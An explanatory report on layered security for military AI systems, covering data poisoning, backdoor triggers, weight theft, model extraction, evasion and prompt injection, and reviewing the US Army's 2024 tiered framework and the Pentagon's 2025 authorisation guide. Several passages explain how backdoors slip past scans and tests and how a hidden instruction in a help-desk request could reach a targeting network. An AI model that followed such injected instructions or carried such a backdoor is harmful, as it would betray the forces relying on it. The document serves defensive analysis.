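# Layered security for military AI: how defence in depth applies to models, data and deployment pipelines

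## What defence in depth means for an AI system

Defence in depth means placing several different protections between an attacker and his target, so that he must defeat more than one. A layer is one such protection, or a group of them, at a given point in a system. The idea began in fortification and land warfare, and military computer specialists had adopted it by 2000. Armed forces and their suppliers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as software that recognises objects in drone video and chatbots on military networks, and to the data, computers and delivery systems behind them.

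AI systems give an attacker more to target than ordinary software does. Programmers write an ordinary program's behaviour into its code, but a machine-learning model acquires its behaviour in training, when a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. An attacker can change the model by tampering with the examples, or run it after obtaining the weights. A taxonomy of these attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats them as an addition to conventional hacking, which still works against the underlying computers.

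### From castles to computer networks

Roman armies were the first recorded users of defence in depth, according to EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Defense in depth (computing)*. They used successive lines to wear down an attack instead of trying to stop it at the front.

In February 2000 the Joint Staff, the central planning staff of the US armed forces, published a brochure on protecting military computers that used medieval castles to explain defence in depth. Eleventh-century castles had a wooden tower on a mound, and fire could destroy them. In the next century builders put up stone walls and a stone keep, a last refuge where the garrison could do little but wait. They then added round towers and overhangs from which the garrison could fight. By the thirteenth century an attacker faced a wet ditch, two rings of wall and a strong gatehouse. The Joint Staff drew two principles from these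 changes: add and strengthen barriers, and give the defenders a way to hit back. Sentries also watched the people inside the castle, because a traitor could let attackers in.

The brochure's most useful passage for AI concerns variety. The Joint Staff warned that repeating one method across successive barriers may not stop an enemy who has several methods, and asked for safeguards whose strengths cover each other's weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and code-making agency, likewise asked in an undated paper, *Defense in Depth*, that each mechanism present the adversary with a different obstacle and provide detection as well as protection. The NSA's own example, nested firewalls with one at the outer edge of a network and one further in, does not fit that rule well. The inner firewall can filter more finely, but if both come from one manufacturer, a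 single flaw may open both.

The US Department of Defense also adopted the strategy as policy, in guidance that directed layered protection for its systems and networks. Layering mostly gives the defender time and warning. The NSA assumed that even the best product has weaknesses that an adversary will eventually find. A series of obstacles lowers the adversary's chance of success, raises the risk of getting caught, and may make the break-in too expensive to attempt.

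### One model from collection to disposal

A model that finds vehicles in reconnaissance drone video, for example, is trained on footage that an armed force or a contractor has collected and people have labelled by drawing boxes around the vehicles. This labelled footage is the first asset to protect. The main attack on it is data poisoning, in which an attacker who controls part of the training data inserts or alters examples to change what the model learns. Poisoning can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. NIST gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image model return the attacker's label. On a battlefield, the trigger could be a shape painted on a truck's roof, and the attacker's label could be "no vehicle". The layer that defends against poisoning controls where data comes from,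 through records of origin, checks on suppliers, and screening of images and labels before training.

During training, the asset to protect is the training process, which includes the code, the computers and the working copy of the data. An intruder or a disloyal employee can change the data after the screeners have approved it, or alter the learning procedure instead. The defensive layer at this stage consists of access controls and a record of every change. The DoD (2025) guide to AI cybersecurity also lists two-person approval of changes as a priority for this stage. A developer who starts from someone else's trained model inherits whatever its maker put into it. In *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) expect most organisations to acquire their large language models ready-made, with little or no way to determine the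 risk of running them.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file of weights that training produces. The owner stands to lose more than the money spent on training, because the thief can run the model privately, look for its blind spots and test a disguise before using it against the deployed system. Encryption, restricted storage and access logs protect the file, but they do nothing against model extraction, a slower method in which an attacker sends the model many inputs and works out its details from the outputs. A cap on the number of requests, one of the defences in Communications of the ACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, makes extraction harder.

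Before release, testers run the model on footage that the developers kept out of training. The asset to protect at this stage is the test result, because commanders will use it to decide whether to trust the model. An attacker can corrupt the test footage or rely on a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in it. A poisoned model may score as well as a clean one on footage without the trigger. The defensive layer is a separate group of testers who use their own footage, with some acting as the enemy, though nobody can try every possible trigger.

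The model is then sent to the drone for edge deployment, which means it runs on a device in the field instead of in a data centre. The asset at this stage is an unaltered package, and the attack is substitution in transit, a threat the Joint Staff listed in 2000. A digital signature stops most substitutions. The developer's computer derives a short value from the file and signs it with a secret key; the drone's computer derives the value again and does not load the file if the two differ. The signature proves only that the file is the one the developer signed, so a model poisoned months earlier still arrives with a valid signature.

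In flight, the asset to protect is a correct detection, and the typical attack is evasion. The enemy alters the input so that a trained model misreads it, for instance by putting a pattern on a vehicle's roof, and doesn't need access to the training data. Training the model on deceptive examples helps, as does a second kind of sensor or an analyst who looks at the video. Runtime controls, which protect a model in use, include filters, permissions and monitoring. Many of them are in the surrounding hardware and software, which the Pentagon calls the infrastructure layer.

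Those controls matter more if the unit also uses a language model to summarise the detections together with incoming reports. A hostile report could then contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads and may follow, such as an order to leave one road out of the summary. NIST attributes this weakness to combining untrusted text with instructions from a trusted party. The defensive layer here is to restrict the model's permissions tightly, so that it can do little even if it follows hidden instructions.

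When the force retires the model, its weights, training footage and test results remain on drives and returned aircraft. An enemy needs only to recover discarded equipment to get them, so the security layer at this stage is to destroy the data. DoD asks owners to account for all of these items at disposal and, in a cloud, to destroy the encryption keys so nobody can read the stored data. Test results need this protection because they show where the model fails.

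Each attack has to get past only some of these layers, and the protection against it depends on how many. The signature does not protect against poisoned footage, nor does encrypting the weights protect against a painted roof. A backdoor planted in the footage has to get past perhaps three layers: the data screening, the tests before release, and the analyst who watches the video.

### The arithmetic of layers

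Suppose each of those three layers misses the backdoor 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, so that a failure of one layer makes a failure of the others no more likely, the chance that all three miss is the product:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through one attack in a thousand. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same arithmetic to techniques that keep an AI system's own behaviour safe. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail once in ten billion cases, while a single technique ten times as reliable fails once in a hundred. If the ten failures are perfectly correlated, the joint failure rate stays at 10% and nine of the techniques add no protection.

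Real systems fall somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. In the drone case, an intruder might gain access to an administrator's account that controls the training footage, the test footage and the analyst's screen. This example assumes that such a breach happens 2% of the time and that each layer still fails 10% of the time overall.

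1. The shared cause accounts for 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points. The other 8 must come from the 98% of cases without it, so in those cases each layer fails at a rate of 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0816.
2. In those cases the layers fail independently, and all three fail together at a rate of 0.0816³ ≈ 0.000544.
3. Since such cases are 98% of the total, they contribute 0.98 × 0.000544 ≈ 0.00053.
4. The shared cause contributes 0.02. The sum is about 0.0205, or 2.05%.

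The joint failure rate of 2.05% is about twenty times the rate for independent layers. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time. The calculation also helps in deciding where to spend money. Adding a fourth layer exposed to the same cause would lower the joint rate only to about 2.00%. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 1% would lower it to about 1.07%, even if each of the three layers still failed 10% of the time.

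The nuclear industry requires layers of defence to be independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how one tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Separate pieces of software can fail together even without a shared external event. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents built on 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in failures. Nogueira and colleagues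 found that a majority vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have given.

Those results are a reason for caution when using one AI model to guard another. They also weaken the advice in the Communications of the ACM post to combine several models so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. However, the experiments were on computer programs, and the size of the effect may well differ for image recognition.

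A more basic problem is that fixed failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as bearings, better than defences against an attacker who chooses what to send. If a screening tool catches 90% of a test collection of poisoned images, an attacker can look for the kind it misses and send only those. If he finds it, the tool's failure rate against him is close to 100%. He can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

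Feedback helps the attacker even more. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attempts, the attacker can see which layer stopped him, and a trick that beats a layer keeps working. He then needs thirty tries on average, ten per layer, instead of the thousand he would need to beat all three at once without feedback. This is a good reason for the NSA's insistence on detection in every layer. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each try, the attacker has only about a 21% chance of making thirty tries unnoticed.

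Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but NIST knows of no comparable proof for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them. A measured failure rate for an AI layer is based on past attacks, so it can help compare two designs but is a poor forecast of what a capable enemy will achieve.

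### What military use changes

A bank or a hospital could suffer most of the attacks above, but armed forces must expect them from other states, which can spend years on one target. The Joint Staff's list of threats included foreign government organisations, spies, hostile insiders, and malicious changes to hardware or software at the factory. An attacker with those means can look for a single cause that would make several layers fail, such as a supplier whose products are used in all of them.

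Kressel and colleagues argue that once sensitive information has changed a model, its owners must treat the model as sensitive too, because a user might extract the information through queries. A model trained on secret footage to find vehicles, for example, therefore belongs on a secret network. This keeps enemies away from the model, but it also excludes many of the outside researchers who might have found its faults.

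An enemy who recovers a downed drone has its processor, its storage and possibly the model weights, and can spend months working on them. The guards, network firewalls and account checks at base can't protect these parts. The only layers that still protect them are those on the aircraft itself, chiefly encryption of the stored weights and tamper-resistant hardware.

Repair is slow as well. An office administrator can often install a security fix overnight, but a unit in the field may have no link over which to download one and no time to take an aircraft out of service. A fix can also harm the model's performance, so DoD wants engineers to retest a model after changes to the software around it. Each patch therefore requires a round of tests, and the weakness remains until they are finished.

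Lost connections undermine the calculation most. An enemy who jams the radio link cuts off every layer that depends on it: the remote monitoring, the analyst and the command that would withdraw a compromised model. Designers have to decide beforehand whether the drone can fly without those layers. If it cannot, the enemy can ground it with a jammer. If it can, the enemy can remove the layers whenever he likes, so the calculation can no longer assume that the shared cause strikes only 2% of the time.

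## The US Army's tiers of protection for AI, 2024

Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, also used the example of a jammed drone when she argued for a new security scheme in December 2024. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes an attack drone that loses its communications near enemy lines and must then navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage using the data it carries. Corrupted data could be catastrophic in that drone, while in a navigation app it might send someone to a closed restaurant. Swanson's office was building the AI Layered Defense Framework so that the Army would spend heavily on protecting the drone and very little on protecting the app.

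### Why the Army wanted tiers

The framework came out of an effort to buy more commercial AI. Young Bang, the senior civilian deputy to the Army's acquisition chief, thought companies would develop better algorithms than the Army could. He and Swanson presented the framework to contractors in May 2024 under the name #DefendAI, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported in *DefendAI*.

The risk of backdoors and poisoned data in outside models was an obstacle to adopting them. In DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), Bang said he wanted to work with industry on tools that would reduce the risks of third-party algorithms, so that the Army could adopt them faster. Examining every product as thoroughly as a weapon would have slowed adoption, because office software would have had to wait for the same review as missile guidance. Swanson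 compared it to fitting a bank vault's lock to a child's piggy bank. Every protection takes money and time, and she wanted the fewest that would bring the risk down to a reasonable level. Bang also hoped to automate the checks.

On 31 July 2024 the Army asked companies to comment on a first version. By then Bang's team had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls against them, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. Swanson intended the result to be a toolkit that programme managers, the officials who run individual purchases, could use to assess their own systems.

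### What each tier receives

The lowest tier depends on Project Linchpin, the Army's central pipeline for training, testing and delivering models. The table's definitions come from Swanson's article, and its examples and protections come from the graphic she and Bang showed in May.

| Tier | Swanson's definition | Nearest group in May | Protection in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Tools of broad value whose compromise could do little harm | Low risk: isolated systems and those for internal users | Light measures that come with Linchpin |
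| Layer 2 | Software of strategic value to fewer users | Medium risk: business systems, such as accounting, and public websites | Reusable measures that suit several similar systems |
| Layer 3 | High-value models whose compromise the Army cannot accept | High risk: weapons and tactical systems | Measures tailored to each use |

The Army's "layers" are tiers, or classes of systems that get the same amount of protection because their compromise would do similar harm. The word is misleading because an attacker who wants a Layer 3 targeting model doesn't have to defeat any Layer 1 tools first. The tiers lead to defence in depth only indirectly, because Swanson wanted every AI system to have the basic measures and more critical systems to have further ones on top, which would put more barriers around the targeting model. She did not say whether the added measures had to work differently from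 the basic ones, as the Joint Staff had advised in 2000.

The May graphic was an upside-down pyramid with high-risk systems at the top. In August, Bang described a pyramid with the strictest controls at the bottom. The design and the criteria were both still changing. "Isolated" describes how easily an attacker can reach a system, while Swanson's layers depend mostly on the harm an attacker could do after reaching it. A chatbot on a public recruiting website is easy to reach but can do limited harm, so it belongs in the middle group under the May scheme and arguably in Layer 1 under Swanson's.

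Swanson also defined risk as the chance of failing to achieve an Army objective, and wrote that some potential for injury must be tolerated. By that definition, a personnel tool that leaked thousands of soldiers' medical records might count as low-risk as long as operations continued.

Neither the article nor the May graphic assigns individual controls to tiers, but three invented tools show how the scheme could work.

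A language model that sorts internal help-desk requests would go in Layer 1, because an attacker who corrupted it could do little more than misroute requests. It would get only the protections that the Linchpin pipeline provides to everyone. *Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024) lists the pipeline's stages: trusted data and labelling, a secure training environment, testing for performance and Trojans (hidden malicious behaviour), and monitoring after delivery.

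A model that forecasts orders for spare parts is a business system and would go in Layer 2. The Army could add a standard screen for altered supplier records and use the same screen in its accounting software. Sharing the screen would save money, but a flaw in it could cause both systems to fail.

A model that finds vehicles in drone video for targeting would go in Layer 3. Its testers might use footage from the region where the drone will fly and try the camouflage that the local enemy uses. Bharat Patel, who led Linchpin, told DefenseScoop that a vision model made for Europe can't be expected to work unchanged in the Pacific, because even the trees are different. Tailored defences also prevent an attacker from practising on a less important system. However, if the vehicle model and the help-desk tool went through the same pipeline, an intruder who controls that pipeline can tamper with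 both.

### The list of ingredients that the Army gave up

A model's tier determines how closely the Army examines it, but not how much the examiners know about it. Bang argued that the Army could keep out poisoned data and Trojans more easily in an environment it owned. That helps with models the Army trains or retrains itself, but it doesn't protect the training a company completes before delivering a model.

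The Army had planned to ask companies for the missing history. Bang discussed an AI bill of materials with AI companies at a meeting in Philadelphia in May 2023, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*. The model for it was the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by a security company that advised the Army on the idea, gives its three parts:

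- a list of the software that the developer used to build and check the model;
- a description of the model, including its structure, its training data, its intended use and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast it learns;
- a history of the data, showing where it came from and what happened to it.

Companies objected to handing over so much. The law firm Wiley explained in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* that they might reasonably fear that a customer could reverse-engineer their algorithms or let a competitor see them. Bang denied any such intention, but on 22 April 2024 he said the Army was working on a "summary card" instead. Demarest (2024) reported in *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* that the card would contain some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. The Army turned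 to improving its own tests. It kept the bill of materials requirement for ordinary software and issued a *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) in August 2024.

Patel told reporters at the same briefing that the Army needed to know how the original model was trained and who had touched it. A summary card of statistics doesn't include that information. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a public collection of vehicle photographs three years earlier, the Army could search full bills of materials for every model trained on the collection. If it had only summary cards, it would have to ask each supplier, or test each model for a trigger that nobody had identified.

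The full list would also have had gaps. Trail of Bits pointed out that it would not record whether an attacker had controlled the order in which a model received its training data, which is one way to poison the model. Suppliers might also miss poisoned data spread across a huge collection of web pages, in which case the list would not show the tampering. Trail of Bits also thought that practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away. The Army therefore gave up a list that suppliers could not yet have produced in full, although even a partial one would have helped in the case of the poisoned photographs.

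Testers can measure a model's performance instead of relying on the supplier's claims. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 images drawn at random from the footage it will process in use, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such footage is below about 0.1%. This result gives no assurance that the model is free of backdoors.

Language models are harder still to test. At a conference in August 2024, Swanson said that ChatGPT may answer the same question differently each time. AFCEA's *U.S. Army’s Advice for Industry About AI-Related Solutions* quotes her asking how the Army could then be sure that a soldier would get the right answer. The Army is still looking for ways to certify AI software whose workings it can't trace back to requirements and source code. It will accept proposals until March 2031, according to Keller's *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning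 assurance*.

### Connections and changes of use

A tier fits a tool only while the tool's connections and purpose stay the same. Suppose an administrator connects the help-desk model to the system that manages accounts on the targeting network, so that it can handle password resets. The model reads text from anyone who can fill in a help-desk form, and it can now act on a Layer 3 system. An attacker with an ordinary office account could hide an instruction in a request and obtain a login for the targeting network. He would have bypassed most of the network's protections by using a tool that the Army had decided needed little protection.

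One remedy is to give each tool the tier of the most sensitive system that acts on its output. This can be expensive, because modern software has many such connections. Suppose the Army has 100 tools, with 80 in Layer 1, 15 in Layer 2 and 5 in Layer 3, and that protecting one tool costs 1, 5 or 50 units depending on its tier. The total is 80 + 75 + 250 = 405 units, against 5,000 if every tool got Layer 3 protection. If ten of the Layer 1 tools feed Layer 3 systems and have to move up, the total more than doubles, to 70 + 75 + 750 = 895 units.

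A cheaper remedy is for the Layer 3 system to treat everything it receives from lower layers as untrusted, for example by requiring a person to approve each password reset. Swanson's article has no rule for either remedy.

Changes of use are harder to notice because the software may stay the same. A division at war might start using the spare-parts model to decide which supplies to ship first. Tampering that would previously have caused a budgeting error could then leave tanks without parts. Swanson wanted managers to assess risks throughout a system's life, but a manager may never hear how a distant division uses a tool, and one who moves it up a tier has to find the money and accept the delay. The Army's separate process for authorising systems offers some help. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval on the Army's office network does not carry over to the field,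 where an AI tool needs another assessment. A move to a new network would therefore prompt a review, but a new purpose on the same network might not.

Assessing tools one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many uses. Swanson's example of a Layer 1 use is a soldier searching for lunch. One such search is of little value to an enemy, but the searches of a whole brigade could reveal the brigade's location.

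### After 2024

No public record shows that the Army adopted the framework. Swanson's article, which described it as still under construction, appears to be the last public account of it. The lack of later accounts is only weak evidence that the Army dropped the framework, because the article refers readers with a military access card to an internal site for more information.

Linchpin has changed since then. In October 2025, Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the office responsible for it, said that it would probably be renamed but that he did not expect the Army to give up the capability. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army would bring Linchpin under its next-generation command network.

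The Army still aims to adopt commercial software quickly, but it now does so mainly by automating security checks. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, described an Army Cyber Command service that assesses uploaded software in about five minutes. An officer there said that a program that passes is secure enough for most Army systems at any classification level. Classification measures secrecy rather than the harm a compromised tool could do, but using one test for most systems is still very different from the tiered protection Swanson illustrated with a vault and a piggy bank.

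Courtney, a Navy officer, proposed in April 2026 that all the services share three tiers of certification: an automated check within 72 hours for low-risk office tools, a 15-day review for tools that support missions, and a full examination for weapons and targeting. He would also bring back the AI bill of materials, whose seven parts would include the origin of any ready-made model in the product. His survey of the Army's methods covers Linchpin but not the 2024 framework.

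In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a platform that scans companies' code for vulnerabilities and prepares the paperwork for approval. The Army says it can cut evaluations from months to minutes, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. Reviews may still take consequences into account, since the Army's acting chief information officer said in September that the platform would weigh risk against mission requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. Officials also still make the final decision. But scanning a program's code would not find a backdoor in a model's weights.

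## The Pentagon's 2025 guide: authorising the system around the model

Before a US military system goes into use, an authorising official has to accept its security risk, a decision called the authorisation to operate. These officials have long experience of judging servers and networks. A model is harder to judge because nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave.

The Pentagon's chief information officer published advice on the problem in July 2024 and revised it on 14 July 2025. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* divides an AI system into two parts, of which only the infrastructure layer needs an authorisation. ("Tailoring" means adapting a standard list of security measures to a particular system.) The guide describes the infrastructure layer as a "security wrapper" because it detects and responds to attacks as well as running the model.

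The model goes through a shorter process, Assess Only, which the Pentagon uses for components that are not complete systems. A team checks the model and adds the results to the infrastructure layer's security file. The file then shows who supplied the model, how they trained it, and what the scans and tests found. The authorising official bases the decision on the whole file.

This arrangement saves time, because adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation. A unit could replace its vehicle-finding model every month as the enemy changed its camouflage. The authorising official can still demand a new decision if a model changes the risk. The model can also inherit protections such as login checks and encryption from the infrastructure layer, so its developers don't have to build their own. But if ten models inherit the same login check, one flaw in it exposes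 all ten. DoD's design principles include keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, which is hard to do when models inherit their protections.

DoD also requires a written agreement on what an AI system and an outside system may do when they exchange data. The Army's tiers had no rule for connections. Under DoD's rule, somebody would have had to describe and sign for the connection between the help-desk model and the targeting network's accounts in the earlier example.

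The wrapper controls who can access the model and what it can connect to, but gives much less protection against wrong answers. If a backdoor makes the vehicle model report "no vehicle", the infrastructure layer delivers the report because it is a normal message in the normal format.

### One image model at the gates

A gate is a check that a model has to pass before it moves to the next stage. DoD tells developers to agree with their authorising official on what each gate must establish. It doesn't prescribe one set of gates, and it admits that no single standard of sufficient evidence exists. The eight gates below are for a contractor's model that finds vehicles in drone video, and they follow the order of DoD's advice.

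Each gate uses numbered security measures, called controls, from a catalogue that NIST maintains. The letters in a control's label stand for its family, such as SR for supply-chain risk. The threats come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE keeps it up to date based on real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, so it can't include a technique that nobody has yet seen or tried.

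The contractor comes under review first. DoD's table for this stage lists one threat, which is that an adversary gets in by compromising the hardware, data, software or model that a supplier provides. The controls include a review of the supplier (SR-6) and a record of where components came from (SR-4). DoD's text gives SR-8 as its example of a supply-chain control. *Supply Chain Risk Management*, from the US government's cloud-approval programme FedRAMP, describes SR-8 as an agreement that suppliers will report compromises, so it doesn't involve checking them. The contractor would have to tell the Pentagon if it discovered that an intruder had altered its footage, but SR-8 wouldn't help if the contractor never found out.

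At the next gate, the development environment, which is the computers on which engineers train the model, needs its own authorisation. The threats DoD identifies at this gate are poisoning, unauthorised access, wrong settings, and the use of stolen training data to build a substitute model. Separation of duties (AC-5) could mean that the person who labels footage cannot start a training run, and that the engineer who starts it cannot change labels. Least privilege (AC-6) gives each of them only the access their job requires. System monitoring (SI-4) and log reviews (AU-6) may reveal someone who gets around both controls.

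The integrity check (SI-7) uses software to compare the data and the model with an earlier record and report any difference. It can detect a label that someone changed after the record was made, but it misses footage that was already poisoned when it arrived, because the record includes that footage.

Code review (SA-11(1)) uses a program that searches source code for mistakes without running it. It might find an error that an attacker could use to take over the computer, such as one in the script that opens video files. It can't review what the model has learned, because the weights contain no written instructions.

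Testing (SA-11) covers both parts of the system. Administrators scan the infrastructure layer and fix any flaw rated high or critical. If they cannot fix one, the authorising official can refuse to authorise the system or accept the risk in a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with dates for dealing with them. Other testers measure how well the model finds vehicles. DoD also wants trials in realistic conditions with an active opponent, because it doesn't expect supplier checks to be enough.

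At deployment, the evidence about the model goes into the file for the drone's computer. DoD's table for this stage lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction and attempts to overload the system. One control is input validation (SI-10), which rejects data that breaks the rules for acceptable input. It would reject a corrupted video file but accept a clear picture of a truck with a deceptive pattern on its roof, because the picture is still valid input.

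Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. At this stage, SI-4 means watching the system for signs of attack, and continuous monitoring (CA-7) means checking regularly that the protections still work. The responsible team must review the controls at least once a year. DoD warns that an enemy can attack the monitoring by flooding the system with misleading data. The enemy might, for example, set out hundreds of cheap decoy trucks so that analysts spend their day on false detections.

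Media sanitisation (MP-6) is the control for disposal, the last stage, when the unit erases the model and its records. DoD's appendix has no separate threat table for this stage.

### What a signature on a model file proves

Evidence from one gate is useful at the next only if the file is still the same. If someone substitutes a different model on the way to the drone, the authorising official can't rely on tests of the original vehicle model, however careful they were. Cryptographic signing can prevent this. According to Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), who worked at NIST and the NSA, a signature on software establishes that a particular party signed it and that nobody has modified it since.

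Neither fact shows that the model was sound when it was signed, so a model poisoned beforehand still passes the check. An intruder who steals the contractor's signing key can also alter the model and sign it again, and it will pass.

An attacker might reinstall an old model that the contractor withdrew because of a known weakness, since its signature is still valid. DoD's tables include one control for keeping earlier configurations, so that a unit can go back if an update fails (CM-2(3)), and another for removing earlier versions of software (SI-2(6)). A unit could do both by deleting the old model from the drone and keeping a copy in a guarded store.

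DoD's guide does not mention signed model files. Its nearest control for models is SI-7(15), which requires an organisation to authenticate components cryptographically before installing them. The control's text, given in STIG Viewer's *Code Authentication*, has a blank where the organisation lists the components to cover, so model weights get this protection only if the organisation includes them. A stricter control, CM-14, blocks the installation of a component until its signature has been verified, but it does not appear in DoD's tables. Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components* gives patches and device drivers as examples of components it could cover.

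DoD also lists SI-7 and its variants only in the development table, not the deployment table, although an attacker may well substitute the file after development ends. A drone's standard list of controls may require a check anyway, since DoD's tables list only priorities. For industrial equipment, MITRE's *Code Signing* (2019) recommends that the device itself verify the supplier's signature before it accepts new firmware, the basic software that runs it. The same rule would suit a drone that receives its models from a laptop in the field.

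The evidence would be stronger if the testers, as well as the contractor, signed the exact file they had tested. The drone could then refuse any model that didn't carry both signatures. An intruder would need both signing keys to install his own model, though the testers might still have missed a backdoor in the model they signed.

Signature checks don't work for a model that keeps learning in the field, because the first update changes its weights and they no longer match the signature. DoD lists continued training after deployment as a threat and leaves each organisation to decide when training should stop. For a drone that depends on signatures, the simplest solution is to stop training before the contractor signs the model.

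### Why a clean scan says little about the model

Much of the evidence in the security file comes from vulnerability scanners. A typical scanner identifies the programs on a computer and compares their versions with a public list of known flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. If the drone uses an old video library with a published flaw, the scanner reports the flaw and an administrator installs the new version. Some model files can contain executable code, and a malware scanner may recognise code that other attackers have used.

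A backdoor learned in training does not appear on such a list. It exists in one set of weights, with no version number to compare or patch to install, and usually only the attacker knows about it. DoD acknowledges in its own threat table that flaws from poisoned data may not be easy to detect, and Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque".

Once researchers had found a backdoor in a popular public model, they could publish a fingerprint of the file, and the Pentagon could scan for copies. But the scan would miss a copy that a contractor had trained further on drone footage, because the training would have changed the model's weights and therefore its fingerprint, perhaps without removing the backdoor.

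DoD also tells developers to use scanning tools made for AI, but says these do not yet replace ordinary scanners on the infrastructure layer. Ordinary scans can check the software around a model for known flaws, but they can't find a flaw that the model learned. Researchers have built tools that look for backdoors directly, with mixed results.

Responsibility for such a flaw is also unclear. DoD says that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, because an expert in network security can't be expected to know how often a vehicle detector should miss a truck under trees. But a backdoor is a security attack that appears only as bad performance, and only when the trigger is present. The security team may see clean scans while the testers see good scores. Unless a particular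 person is accountable for the risk of deliberate tampering, the backdoor can reach the drone even if both groups do their jobs properly.

### MITRE's more detailed method

DoD's tables give a single paragraph of general advice for all 23 deployment threats, followed by a separate, long list of controls. An engineer worried about model extraction can't tell from the tables which controls would help.

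SAFE-AI, the MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, connects the two. It also starts from ATLAS and the NIST catalogue, but for each threat it shows which controls apply and what risk remains after someone has applied them. It divides a system into four elements where DoD has two:

- the environment, which includes the network, computers and storage;
- the platform, which is the operating system and the application and AI software;
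- the model;
- the data used for training and tuning.

Every risk must be addressed in at least one element, and the advice for a single control can differ between elements. For the vehicle model, an assessor would ask who can access the storage drives and, separately, where the footage on them came from. DoD treats the training data as part of the model, so a team that looked only at the finished weights could more easily overlook it. MITRE also provides more than thirty pages of interview questions and answers for assessors, because people trained on ordinary systems may not know what to ask about AI.

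The statement of remaining risk is probably the most useful part for an authorising official, because a list of completed controls can give the impression that a problem is solved. An entry noting that provenance checks were complete but could have missed subtle poisoning would give the official a reason to keep an analyst watching the video.

SAFE-AI covers less of the process than DoD's advice does. It adds to three of the seven steps in the government's standard risk process (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them) but leaves authorisation and monitoring unchanged. It also excludes reliability, so it doesn't settle who should be responsible for a backdoor that looks like poor performance. SAFE-AI is a proposal from MITRE, a research organisation, and has no official force. The two documents would work well together, because MITRE's questions would produce better evidence for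 the file that DoD's process sends to the authorising official.

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI partly because NIST had no guidance on securing AI systems. NIST has since begun to fill the gap. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which Farmer and Abutouq describe in *Cybersecurity Insight*.

### What organisations may leave out

DoD's document is guidance. Pentagon organisations must still authorise their systems, but they choose which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and record departures from the standard list in a security plan. David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network in 2024 that an AI supplement his team had written to the standard controls was "a little bit more vague" than others of its kind, "but it's a start". Some vagueness is sensible when one document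 has to cover office chatbots and weapons, but it also means that two organisations can follow the advice and protect similar models very differently. Contractors are bound mainly by their contracts, although Congress has since imposed duties in the 2026 defence act.

The advice is not retroactive, but DoD wants owners of systems already in operation to use it when they upgrade those systems, where feasible, and in their annual reviews. A vehicle model that entered service in 2023 could therefore go without these checks for some time, and older models are likely to have the poorest records of their training data.

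DoD also leaves out zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. DoD's reason is that zero trust protects data whether or not a system contains AI. That is true, but an intruder with an engineer's stolen password is a serious threat to training data, and a team that wants to stop one has to combine the guide with separate instructions on zero trust.

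The most significant exception allows an authorising official to accept an AI system that nobody monitors, if the official documents the reasons and obtains an exception to policy. A drone that keeps radio silence can't send monitoring data, so some exceptions are unavoidable. Commanders learn from the paperwork that a layer is missing, but the paperwork doesn't replace that layer. In the earlier calculation with three layers that each miss 10% of attacks independently, removing one raises the share that gets through from 0.1% to 1%.

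### Changes since July 2025

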